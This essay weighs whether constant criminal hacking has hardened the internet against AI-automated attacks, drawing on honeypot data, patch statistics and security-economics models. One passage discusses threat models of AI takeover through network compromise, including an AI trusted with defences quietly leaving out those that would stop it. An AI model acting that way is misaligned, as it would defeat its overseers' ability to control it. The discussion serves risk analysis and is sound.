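# Does constant criminal hacking prepare the internet for AI-automated attacks?

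## The claim that constant crime has already hardened the internet

Criminals attack computers on the internet around the clock, mostly with automated tools that try one address after another. They are looking for data to hold for ransom, passwords to steal or machines to rent out. Ambient criminal pressure is a name for this constant stream of for-profit attacks on anything connected to the internet.

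Some people find it reassuring that criminals constantly attack the internet, because they think this has already forced owners to repair most of the weaknesses an AI-automated attack could use. We call this the hardening claim. An AI-automated attack is one in which an AI system chooses and carries out most steps without a person directing them. The reasoning is that thieves have been trying every system for decades, so they have already broken into whatever they could, and the owners have since repaired it. The claim is relevant both to the everyday worry that cheap AI tools will let many more people break into many more systems and to the more extreme prospect of a networked takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting, decisive power mainly by compromising computers over networks.

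### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the hardening claim has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Criminals attack weak systems constantly.
2. Somebody notices the attacks.
3. Noticed attacks lead to repairs.
4. The repairs cover most systems.
5. An AI attacker would need the same weaknesses that criminals use.
6. So little is left for an AI attacker.

The premises are more plausible individually than together, because each step leaves out some weak systems. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals attack 80% of weak systems, that somebody notices in 80% of those cases, and that 80% of the noticed attacks lead to a repair. Then only about half of the weak systems get repaired (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and premise 4 is barely true.

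A good reply in defense of the claim is that an attack on one company can prompt the maker of its software to fix the flaw for every customer, including those that criminals never attacked. The strength of this reply depends on how the fix gets from the maker to each machine.

Premise 5, which concerns attackers, could fail even if the other four held. An AI system might find weaknesses that people have missed, or exploit ones that criminals know about but don't think are worth the effort.

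### One device, from sale to end of life

The Larkfield 2 is a hypothetical home router. A small company sells 200,000 of them from 2018 onwards. They all run the same software, so they all have the same flaws, one of which lets a stranger on the internet change the router's settings without the password. A flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit is called a vulnerability. Nobody knows about this one for two years.

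In March 2020 a security researcher finds the vulnerability and writes privately to the company. Until the company receives the letter, the vulnerability is an unknown flaw, or zero-day, which means the maker has not yet had a chance to issue a patch. "Unknown" means only that the maker doesn't know about the flaw. A criminal or a spy agency may have been using it for months.

In June the company's programmers release a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. They publish a notice with it, and the flaw gets a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Specialists call a known flaw like this an n-day. The notice is meant for owners, but criminals also read it and learn that every Larkfield 2 with the old software has a flaw worth looking for.

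The Larkfield 2 does not update itself, so a patch protects a router only once someone installs it. One owner installs the June patch in August, which gives that router a patch lag, the time between the patch's release and its installation, of two months. Another owner never hears about the patch and never installs it. Meanwhile, a gang builds an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability, and begins attacking in July. The time to exploit, counted from the disclosure or patch to the first known attack, is one month. If the gang had started attacking in May, before the patch, the time to exploit would be negative.

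The gang captures 30,000 routers and runs them as a botnet, a set of compromised machines under one operator's control. (A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without a person directing each step.) The routers still provide internet access, so their owners have little reason to notice the compromise, which casts some doubt on premise 2.

In 2024 the company stops issuing patches, which makes the Larkfield 2 an end-of-life device. Tens of thousands still work and stay plugged in. When another researcher publishes a second flaw in 2025, the company doesn't patch it, so the only remedy is to unplug or replace the router. These routers are now part of the long tail, which consists of the many systems that owners patch very late or never, or that run software with few users and little scrutiny.

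Attackers can exploit real flaws faster than this. The makers of Vite, a tool for building websites, patched a critical vulnerability on 10 November 2026, and the first exploit for it appeared five days later, according to HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files*. *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), from the security company CrowdSec, uses data from working servers to cover 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers exploited 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. The data leave out flaws that nobody exploited, so they show how quickly criminals exploit the flaws they want, but not what share of all flaws they want.

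### What an unprotected machine receives in a day

Researchers measure background attack traffic with network telescopes and honeypots. A network telescope is a set of unused internet addresses that researchers monitor. No one has a reason to contact these addresses, so all the traffic they receive is unsolicited. A honeypot is a decoy machine set up to look vulnerable and respond to visitors, which lets its operators see what the visitors try next.

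*A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) measured the traffic reaching 336 small machines that were rented from five cloud companies and configured not to reply. Over eighteen days in April 2025, the machines together received about 5.7 million packets (small units of data) a day, or roughly one every five seconds per machine.

Much of this traffic was not an attack on the machines. Some packets came from organisations that map the internet for research or defence, and some were meant for whoever had rented the address before. Others were replies from the victims of attacks elsewhere, in which the attacker floods a target with traffic under forged return addresses. Kempen and colleagues count 61.1 million of these reply packets, which would be more than half of everything the machines received. Scanning also varied by address. The team compared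 its machines with two older telescopes and identified 941,000 scanners (sources that probe many addresses in turn), of which only 0.6% appeared at all three.

A decoy computer that responds to connections shows more about what attackers want than one that doesn't. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes one such decoy at the University of Dhaka, with two remote-login services exposed to the internet. (APNIC allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.) The first attack came within an hour. Over twelve days the decoy received 63,247 attacks, about 5,270 a day, and fourteen of them led to an attempt to download malicious software.

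OffSeq's *Mirage field report* shows the same steep drop from contact to break-in. OffSeq sells this kind of monitoring. In the 27 days to 20 July 2026, its decoys logged 5.4 million events labelled with a specific known flaw. When OffSeq sorted them, 98% were password guesses and bare connections, and only 3,572, or 0.066%, carried a real exploit. That is still about one every eleven minutes across all the decoys. About half of the exploits used a single flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, for which a patch has been available since 2021. Another vendor's decoys, imitating other products, might well produce a different mix.

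*Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a ten-year study in which scanning rose from 11 million packets a day in 2015 to 345 million in 2024. In the paper's own ten-day sample from January 2025, the busiest 1% of sources sent 81% of the traffic. A common target was Telnet, an old remote-login service still found on ageing home devices.

Premise 1 is therefore only partly true. Attackers probe constantly and reach a new machine within an hour. But most probes test for weak passwords, and the exploits OffSeq caught mostly targeted a short list of web flaws. A machine with a different vulnerability can receive thousands of probes a day without any of them testing for it.

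### Scanning and repair are different things

Scanning a machine does not change it. The company Censys scans the whole internet and records which software versions it finds. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its data on four business products between January 2024 and May 2026. For all four, the share of machines on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Anyone with a scanner could have found these machines for more than two years. Pogorelec describes them as probably abandoned, which would explain why nobody upgraded them.

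Some scanning is meant to get weak systems fixed. The nonprofit Shadowserver scans the internet daily and reports weak systems to those responsible for them. Its *CRITICAL: Vulnerable Exchange Server Report* (2021), whose description it updated in August 2026, still covers the 2021 Exchange flaw that attackers tried to exploit most often in OffSeq's decoys. According to OffSeq, criminals drop an exploit only when it stops working, and old ones like this still work somewhere.

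Even a break-in does not always lead to a repair. HoneyLabs' *583 servers scanned SSH for 28 hours* traces a burst of scanning in September 2026 to 583 machines. Most were mail servers belonging to small organisations, and someone else was apparently using them without the owners' knowledge. Two thirds of the servers that HoneyLabs could date ran an operating system that had stopped receiving security updates between one and six years earlier. If HoneyLabs is right about who was in control, these servers had gone through everything premise 1 describes and were then used to attack others.

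The best evidence for the hardening claim in this material is Cleo MFT, a file-transfer product that Censys also tracked. Its users upgraded at a median rate of 1.9% a month until the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed two critical flaws as under active attack and a ransomware gang, Cl0p, claimed responsibility for attacks. The criminals got owners to act quickly, and by January 2025, 63% of the Cleo machines that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version. The announcement of new flaws in Jenkins, a tool for programmers, made little difference to its users, who upgraded at 5% to 9% a month before and after.

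The claim also tends to overlook the new machines that are constantly being added to the internet. Censys counted 164,088 addresses with AI-related software open to the internet in October 2025 and 267,915 nine months later. The most common product was n8n, which people use to connect AI agents to other services. Among n8n servers that reported a version, 76% ran a release affected by at least one flaw of the highest severity class, so any lessons that owners of older software had learned from crime had not made these servers secure.

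### Three versions of the claim

People who say the internet is already hardened may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be nearly irrelevant to another.

The most modest version of the claim is that well-defended organisations, such as large banks or cloud companies with their own security staff, are ready for AI-automated attacks. Evidence that these organisations patch known flaws quickly would support it, as would trials in which capable AI systems failed against actively defended networks. Successful AI-automated attacks on these organisations would count against it, especially attacks through unknown flaws, which prompt patching cannot prevent. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, takes a similar position in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. He argues that criminals automated their attacks decades ago and that basic defences, properly applied,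 stop even the fastest attacks. His argument is about what these defences can do, and many organisations do not apply them.

A much bolder version of the claim is that most connected systems are ready. To support it, scans would have to show old software versions disappearing after attacks on many kinds of product, as happened with Cleo. Evidence against it would include a large, stable population of unpatched or end-of-life devices, worms that infected many systems long after a patch was released, and owners whom nobody can reach. According to a CISA report cited in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the agency often needs subpoenas just to identify who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system, and most of the problems it detects are not fixed in the same year they are detected.

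Several writers reject this second version. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Hackastrophe* (Overcoming Bias) that most software is full of holes and has been protected mainly by the human labour needed to find and use them. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, calls such systems "secure by apathy" because nobody has bothered to attack them. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) warns that AI lets people without skill do what once took experts, and argues that any solution will have to use AI for defence as well. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that these defences will reach small organisations and ordinary people.

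The third version is that a networked takeover is infeasible. Knowing how secure most systems are is not enough to tell whether this is true. An attacker who controlled billions of weak devices might gain no lasting power if people could disconnect the machines that matter and restore them from backups. But control of a handful of central systems might be enough to gain it, even if owners had patched nearly everything else. Fast recoveries from very large compromises would be evidence for this version. An AI system that kept control of important machines while capable people tried to remove it would be evidence against it, as would a demonstration that controlling computers gives an attacker control of much else.

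Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued that hacking is an unreliable route to takeover even for a superintelligent AI. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) summarises his view as "far from a slam dunk". Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario that Buterin was criticising, replies that an AI system trusted to build the world's defences could leave out the ones that would stop it. According to Crowdfund Insider, Buterin said in September 2026 that he was still quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and that the main problem was getting through the transition.

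## How attacks lead to repairs, and where the process stops

Six steps have to happen before a criminal attack makes a system safer. Someone attacks the weakness, the attack harms the owner, the owner notices, someone works out how the attacker got in, the maker writes a patch, and the owner installs it. If any step fails, the system stays as weak as it was.

### The six links

Attacks can expose only the flaws that attackers use. In 2014 an automated bug-finding system called Mayhem found nearly 14,000 vulnerabilities in Debian, a popular version of the Linux operating system, and 250 of them were previously unknown. Debian had been in use for about two decades by then, but attacks over those years had not exposed these 250 flaws. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, treats Mayhem's results as an early sign that machines would find flaws faster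 than people could patch them.

To lead to a repair, the attack then has to cause problems for the owner. In September 2026, HoneyLabs traced mail servers that someone was apparently using to scan other people's machines. If the mail still arrived, their owners had little reason to investigate.

Even a damaging attack can go unnoticed. Healey, who has worked on computer security for an investment bank and the White House, mentions several early intrusions in which spies or thieves stayed hidden for months or years. One was Moonlight Maze, an espionage case that began in the late 1990s.

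An owner who does notice a break-in still has to find out how the attacker got in, and many never do. Deleting a malicious program does not reveal which weakness let it in. Between January 2005 and March 2006, Microsoft's free removal tool deleted 16 million pieces of malicious software from 5.7 million computers, or nearly three per computer, according to Computerworld's *Malware found on about one in 47 PCs*. The figure doesn't prove that intruders kept returning by the same route, since some of the programs probably arrived together.

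The maker also has to write a patch that works on the owner's machine. Apple's Safari 3.2, released in late 2008, required a recent version of the Mac operating system. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, estimate that this requirement kept an additional 20% of Safari 3 users from updating.

Finally, someone has to install the patch. Microsoft released a patch in July 2003 for the flaw that the Blaster worm exploited in August. The worm could infect a computer without its user making "any mistake beyond leaving a system unpatched" (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*, 2003).

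For a flaw in a widely used product, the first five links need to hold only once, so the hardening claim is more plausible than the 80% arithmetic in the previous section suggests. But installation has to succeed separately on every machine. A maker also can't patch an owner's weak password, so the owner has to notice and fix it alone.

### A proof that reacting can work

The best formal support for the claim that constant attacks harden the internet is *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009). It proves that a defender who only responds to attacks can do nearly as well as one who planned the defence in advance with full knowledge of the system.

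Their game takes place on a network of points joined by arrows. Each point is a situation the attacker can bring about, such as controlling a company's web server, and each arrow is a step from one situation to the next. Some points carry a reward. The customer database, for instance, may hold credit card numbers that the attacker can sell. The defender has a fixed budget to spread over the arrows, and money on an arrow makes that step more expensive for the attacker. An attack *a* against a defence *d* costs the attacker

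cost(a, d) = Σ d(e) / w(e),

summed over every arrow *e* on the attacker's path. Here d(e) is the money on the arrow, and w(e) is its attack surface, a measure of how hard that step is to defend. The attacker's return on attack is the total reward along the path divided by this cost.

In each round, the defender divides the budget among the arrows, the attacker sees the division and picks a path, and the defender then learns which arrows the attacker used. The reactive defender knows nothing about the network at the start and puts no money on an arrow until someone attacks through it. After each attack, the defender shifts part of the budget towards the arrows just used, favouring those that are easier to defend. Earlier attacks still count, so the defender doesn't spend the whole budget on the latest one.

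Barth and colleagues compare this defender with the best fixed proactive defence, meaning the best single division of the budget that someone with complete knowledge of the network could choose at the start and keep. They define the competitive ratio as the attacker's overall return against the reactive defender divided by the return against the fixed defence. They prove that, for any positive ε, this ratio is at most 1 + ε once the game has lasted enough rounds. If ε is 0.01, the attacker eventually does at most 1% better against the reactive defender. The proof holds for any sequence of attacks, including irrational ones.

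The number of rounds needed can be large. Barth and colleagues also prove a bound on how much more profit per round the attacker makes against the reactive defender. Its main term is B√(ln|E| / 2T), where B is the budget, |E| the number of arrows and T the number of rounds. For a network of 100 arrows, each with an attack surface of 1, the full bound is about 21% of the budget after 100 rounds and less than 2% after 10,000.

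Reacting to attacks can even beat planning for them when the planner doesn't know what attackers want. Suppose a company has ten equally exposed servers, and only one holds anything valuable. A planner who can't tell which one will spread the security budget evenly, and the attacker's return will be ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected the right server. A reactive defender learns which server matters by watching the attacks.

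The result rests on assumptions that Barth and colleagues state plainly:

- The defender can observe past attacks, for example through an intrusion detection system.
- No single attack is catastrophic, so the defender survives to use what it taught.
- The budget is liquid, meaning that the defender can move money and staff to a new problem without penalty.
- Each extra dollar spent on a step raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. This describes a manager dividing up a security team better than it describes a single bug that one patch removes.

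### Owners who do not fit the model

A bank with its own security staff comes fairly close to these assumptions. The owner of an ageing home router does not.

If an owner never sees the attacks, an attacker can use the same path every night and the owner will still spend nothing on defending it.

Barth and colleagues compare the reactive defender with the best defense the same budget could have bought in advance. If that budget is zero, the comparison is meaningless, because both defenders do equally badly and a competitive ratio near 1 doesn't mean that either is secure. A small budget also often can't be shifted from one defense to another. A clinic with one part-time technician, for example, has no spare staff to move from the firewall to the database.

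Barth and colleagues themselves say that reactive security is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to apply the lesson. The problem gets worse when many owners suffer the same large loss at once. An owner can normally learn from someone else's disaster and hire specialists for the repairs. If thousands of companies lose their systems in the same week, nobody has an earlier victim to learn from and they all need the same specialists. A milder version has already happened. After the Slammer worm of January 2003, the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched. The bank lost millions of dollars but was still able to apply what it had learned.

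The reactive strategy itself also creates a problem for the hardening claim, even when owners meet every assumption. The defender spends nothing on arrows that nobody has attacked, which saves money against criminals who keep wanting the same things. But an attacker with different aims, or with the skill to take a step that criminals never took, meets no defense at that step the first time. Over thousands of rounds, that one attack hardly changes the average, so the average is a poor measure of the defense if that attack is the one that matters.

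### Why owners wait to be attacked

Barth and colleagues show that reacting to attacks can work. Böhme and Moore (2010) explain why an owner might prefer to react even when known defences are for sale. In their "iterated weakest link" model, a defender faces several possible threats and can buy a defence against each. The defender knows what the defences cost but is unsure which attacks are cheapest to carry out. The attacker knows, and in each round uses the cheapest attack not yet blocked, if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

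Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must choose all the defences at the start with one who can add more later. Their worked example has 25 threats and an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each further one to cost $1,000 more than the one before.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if the defender chooses only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, if the defender can add more | Rounds with an attack |
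|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Low (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At low uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks than one with only one chance to buy, but earns a return of 52.8% on security spending instead of 31.2%. The defender learns from the attacks where to spend, and wastes less on threats that never come. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance buys nothing, while one who can wait still buys seven defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches in the news may be side effects of sensible policies. Waiting looks less attractive when defences need a large investment up front. At moderate uncertainty, a defender facing such costs buys more protection at the start.

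In the first row of the table, where there is no uncertainty, the defender blocks 11 of the 25 threats and never suffers an attack. The attacker ignores the other 14 because they cost more to use than they bring in, so the defender has no reason to fix them. The system would look secure from its record. But if new tools made every attack $5,000 cheaper, five of those 14 threats would become profitable, and an attacker who didn't care about profit could already use all of them.

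Fraud on British payment cards followed the same pattern as the model. When UK banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Criminals then moved, faster than the banks had planned for, to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and to purchases that didn't require presenting the card. Böhme and Moore report that losses from those purchases rose much higher than the banks had forecast.

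In both models, the owner repairs a system that is already running. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to the stage when programmers are still writing the software. One improvement at that stage can protect every future customer. Microsoft is the clearest example of a company that made such improvements because of attacks.

### What Microsoft changed after the worms

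Between 2001 and 2003, Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster and other worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security* credits the company's new focus on security to four pieces of malicious software as much as to its chairman, Bill Gates. Customers and governments were also pressing Microsoft to change. Scott Shapiro's book *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, which Healey quotes, says 8,500 employees stopped work on new Windows features while security engineers retrained them for two months.

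*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the development programme that came out of this effort. Designers work out what an attacker might want from each component and how they could reach it. Programmers scan their code for common mistakes and test it with malformed input, and a separate team reviews the product before release. Features that few people need are off by default. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company formally launched the programme in July 2004.

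The early results were good. In the first 320 days after each release, Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins of the two highest severity levels for Windows 2000 and 9 for its successor, Windows Server 2003, the first operating system built with most of the new methods. Bulletins for SQL Server 2000, a database product, fell from 13 in the 15 months before a security overhaul to 3 in the 15 months after it. Critics objected that Microsoft had rated the Windows 2000 bulletins on a different scale, but according to the company's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), staff had re-rated them on the new one. A later count in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives totals of 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a drop of about 60% instead of nearly 80%.

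The bulletins include only flaws that people found and Microsoft fixed, and nobody knows how many remained. Lipner and Howard, who worked on the programme, wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims for it. Comparing the severity of the same flaw in old and new versions gives better evidence. In one bulletin, Microsoft rated a flaw in the Windows component LSASS as critical on Windows 2000 and Windows XP but low on the newer Windows Server 2003.

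Security settings on home computers changed too. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with a firewall, a filter that blocks unwanted connections, but left it off by default. Within days of the Blaster outbreak in August 2003, the company said it would ship XP with the firewall on. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned on an improved firewall and automatic updates by default. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that people often ignored security features for fear that "something might break".

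Microsoft later said that people with Service Pack 2 were 13 to 15 times less likely to be infected by some of the most common malicious software than people with earlier versions of XP, according to Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?*. The removal tool's records show a similar difference. In a June 2006 story reposted by Information Security News, Service Pack 2 machines made up 89% of the computers the tool had cleaned, mainly because it ran most often on those machines. After Microsoft adjusted for the number of scans, their share fell to 3%. Some of the difference may come from the owners, since people who install a big update are probably more careful in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain by that alone.

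The improvements did much less to stop programs that people are tricked into installing. eWeek also reported high rates of rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, on machines with Service Pack 2.

This is strong evidence that attacks can lead to repairs on a huge scale, but the attacks were unusually conspicuous. Slammer carried no malicious payload and did its damage by flooding networks with traffic, so it is hard to see how anyone made money from it. According to Healey, intruders had few easy ways to profit from break-ins in those years, and professional criminals grew in number only in the mid-2000s. Most profit-seeking criminals would rather not be noticed, so the constant attacks behind the hardening claim may put less pressure on software makers than a few years of easily noticed worms did.

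### Updates that install themselves

Microsoft's better code protected people who bought new versions. Automatic updates helped with the last link, installation, on machines that people already owned.

*Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2006) used records from Microsoft's update servers. When people downloaded Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, fewer than 5% had all the latest patches, and 60% were still on the original 2001 release. By January 2006, with automatic updates on by default, more than 90% of the roughly 300 million computers contacting the service were fully patched. When Microsoft released a new security patch during the study, the share of machines that still needed it fell below 20% by the end of that day.

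The two groups are not quite comparable. The earlier figure comes from people who downloaded Service Pack 2 from one server, mostly by hand, and the later one from machines that contacted the update service. The later figure therefore leaves out computers that never contacted the service, for example because their owners had turned updates off. The true improvement was probably smaller than the jump from 5% to 90%, though still very large.

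Web browsers allow a fairer comparison because, in the late 2000s, several ran on similar computers but updated in different ways. Google (2008) reported that over 18 months the share of people with a fully patched browser never rose above 83.3% for Firefox, 65.3% for Safari, 56.1% for Opera and 47.6% for Internet Explorer. Google then released Chrome, which checked for updates every five hours and installed them without asking the user. Duebendorfer and Frei used the logs of Google's web servers to measure how many people had the newest version of each browser 21 days after its release. The figures below are for each browser's best recent release.

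| Browser | How it updated | On the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatically, without asking | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded automatically, then asked for one click | 85% |
| Safari | Through the operating system's update service | 53% |
| Opera | By reinstalling, with about ten decisions to make | 24% |

Duebendorfer worked at Google, and Chrome was so new that its users may have been unusually keen on technology. The order still matches the amount of work each browser required of its users. Opera's users faced much the same web threats as Chrome's, but three quarters of them still had an old version after three weeks.

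Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns that exploiting a flaw gets easier and cheaper after the fix comes out. An attack that leads to a patch can therefore make the machines that install it safer and leave the rest more exposed than before. Few copies of a browser that updates itself stay unpatched, but routers like the Larkfield 2 don't update themselves, so they stay exposed if their owners never hear about the patch.

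### When the harm falls on strangers

Some owners would not install the patch even if they heard about it, and that choice would be in their own interest. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. Suppose the 30,000 captured Larkfield routers knock other people's websites offline and cause $3 million of damage, or $100 per router. Replacing every router at $60 each would cost less than the damage, but each owner would be paying to protect somebody else. Mirai, a botnet built largely from cameras and home routers, caused damage of this kind in 2016.

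Careful owners also suffer when others are careless. Grossklags and Johnson (2009), in *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, study networks in which one badly protected member can put all the others at risk. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* distinguishes protection, which benefits everyone on a network, from self-insurance, which benefits only the person who pays for it. A company with good backups, a simple form of self-insurance, can recover from an attack quickly and cheaply, but it then has less reason to close the hole that lets attackers use its machines against others.

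Neither of the two formal models covers this. Böhme and Moore say theirs leaves out the public costs of insecurity, and that governments may need to act even where waiting is best for the owner. Barth and colleagues count a defence as successful if it makes attacking the company unprofitable, and they expect the discouraged attacker to find honest work or try another organisation. If the attacker tries another organisation, the first company has solved its own problem, but the internet as a whole may be no safer. Böhme and Moore describe the same movement among internet providers, with attackers gathering at the most irresponsible ones and leaving only when the provider cleans up or shuts down.

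Sometimes a government repairs the damage itself. After the Chinese-linked group Hafnium broke into tens of thousands of machines in 2021, the US Department of Justice got a court order allowing officials to enter victims' computers and remove the intruders' software. Healey calls the order unprecedented. The attack was already widely known, but officials still had to clean up machines that their owners had left compromised.

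## Why criminals leave most weak systems alone

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet in a typical year most of them come to no harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why attackers do less harm than they could.

### Mass attacks have to pay on average

An attacker who targets a million people at once can't study each of them. The takings depend on the combined effort that all those people put into defence, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-effort defence, and the attack has to be profitable on average. The common saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link applies to a single victim facing a determined attacker, who will try one weakness after another until one works.

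Their example is a bank account that a stranger could open by knowing the name of the customer's dog. Finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name costs $2 to find, one name in a thousand opens an account, and each opened account yields $500. The attacker would spend $2 million to collect $500,000. Attackers leave those thousand accounts alone because they can't cheaply identify them.

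Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for a profitable attack as

E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain, counting the attacks that fail, and C is the cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Mass emails and worms meet this condition most easily, because reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. Herley calls such attacks scalable and points out that they are a minority of attack types. If the attacker has to be near the victim or do research on them, twice as many victims cost about twice as much.

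An attacker who can't profitably attack everyone has to pick victims, which is also hard. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the profitable people as among everyone else. By comparison, mammograms come back positive about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it, according to figures Herley cites. Reaching that accuracy took decades of research and millions of examples.

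Breaking in doesn't earn money by itself, either. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with stolen passwords needs people to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. According to Herley, the shortage of these "money mules" limits the business more than any shortage of passwords. Herley also cites a market in which buyers paid $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries. At those prices, the 30,000 captured routers in the Larkfield example would have sold for $3,000 to $5,400.

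These prices are from about 2011, and ransomware has since become a much better way for criminals to make money from companies that can't work without their files. But a home router holds no files worth a ransom, so the old prices are probably still a fair guide to how little a criminal can make from one.

### A clean record is weak evidence

Herley writes that most assets escape attack "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted." A system that has never been broken into may therefore be secure, or attackers may just have left it alone.

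When criminals break into few weak systems, a clean record is only slight evidence that a system is secure. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a large group of systems are weak and that criminals break into 2% of the weak ones each year. After one year, 49.5% of the unharmed systems are weak, and after ten years, 45% still are. If criminals instead broke into half of the weak systems each year, fewer than one in a thousand of the unharmed systems would be weak after ten years.

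The hardening claim takes something like the second case for granted, even though most probes only test for weak passwords.

### What an exploit has to earn

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to a crime group that is choosing which software to attack. They give the value of an attack as

value = (profit per exploit) × (number affected) − (cost to find the vulnerability and build the exploit).

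"Profit per exploit" here means the profit from each victim. The group pays most of the cost before it has any victims, so it needs a lot of them to get the money back. Suppose each victim brings in $2 (all dollar figures here are invented). An exploit that costs $50,000 then needs 25,000 victims to break even, and one that costs $5,000 needs 2,500. The table shows the result for three products, assuming the exploit works on every user.

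| Users of the product | Takings at $2 each | Result if the exploit costs $50,000 | Result if the exploit costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 loss | $3,000 loss |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 loss | $15,000 profit |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 profit | $195,000 profit |

When the cost of an attack falls, criminals start attacking the product with 10,000 users, which they had ignored at the higher cost, even though its owners have done nothing differently.

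An exploit for an obscure product usually costs less to develop, because such products tend to have weaker protection. Carlini and colleagues accept this but argue that the saving is too small to make up for having fewer victims. A program with 10,000 users has a thousandth as many potential victims as one with 10 million, but an exploit for it costs much more than a thousandth as much. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, even though it is the best defended.

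The formula also helps explain why ransomware is so common. Almost everyone wants their files back, so criminals can make the same demand of every victim without learning anything about them. They could often get more money by finding out what each victim would pay most to protect, but this takes too much labour to do for thousands of people. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make this research affordable, and to make exploits cheaper as well. They add that mistakes would reduce profits only slightly, since an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the value.

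At the time, they judged language models worse than human experts at finding vulnerabilities. Models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, says it can do at scale what used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

### Few flaws ever attract an attack

Most published flaws have no recorded attacks, as we would expect if criminals are as selective as these arguments imply. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, from July 2024, covers 237,687 published flaws. Attackers had exploited about 6% of them, or roughly 14,000. Fewer than 5% of the exploited flaws, or about 700, reached more than one in ten organisations, and half of the exploited flaws never reached more than one in 5,000.

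Other counts are even lower. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, which *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) puts at less than 0.75% of all published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a broader catalogue from the security company VulnCheck. That catalogue gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those months, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

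The counts differ because each organisation sees different attacks and has its own standard of evidence. They all miss attacks that nobody noticed, so the true shares must be higher. But even if attackers had used three times as many flaws as Cyentia found, they would still have left more than 80% unused.

Software makers often patch flaws that nobody has attacked, because their own staff or an outside researcher found them first. Large software companies pay outsiders for such reports, and Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. Much of the repair of popular software therefore happens before any criminal gets involved. This early repair is a reason for some confidence in popular software, but it is separate from the claim that criminal attacks harden systems, and it does little for products whose makers can't afford to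 pay researchers.

### Attackers who avoid work

Criminals also tend to keep using the exploits they already have. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) studied attacks on more than a million computers. A single vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks on any given version of a program, and attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

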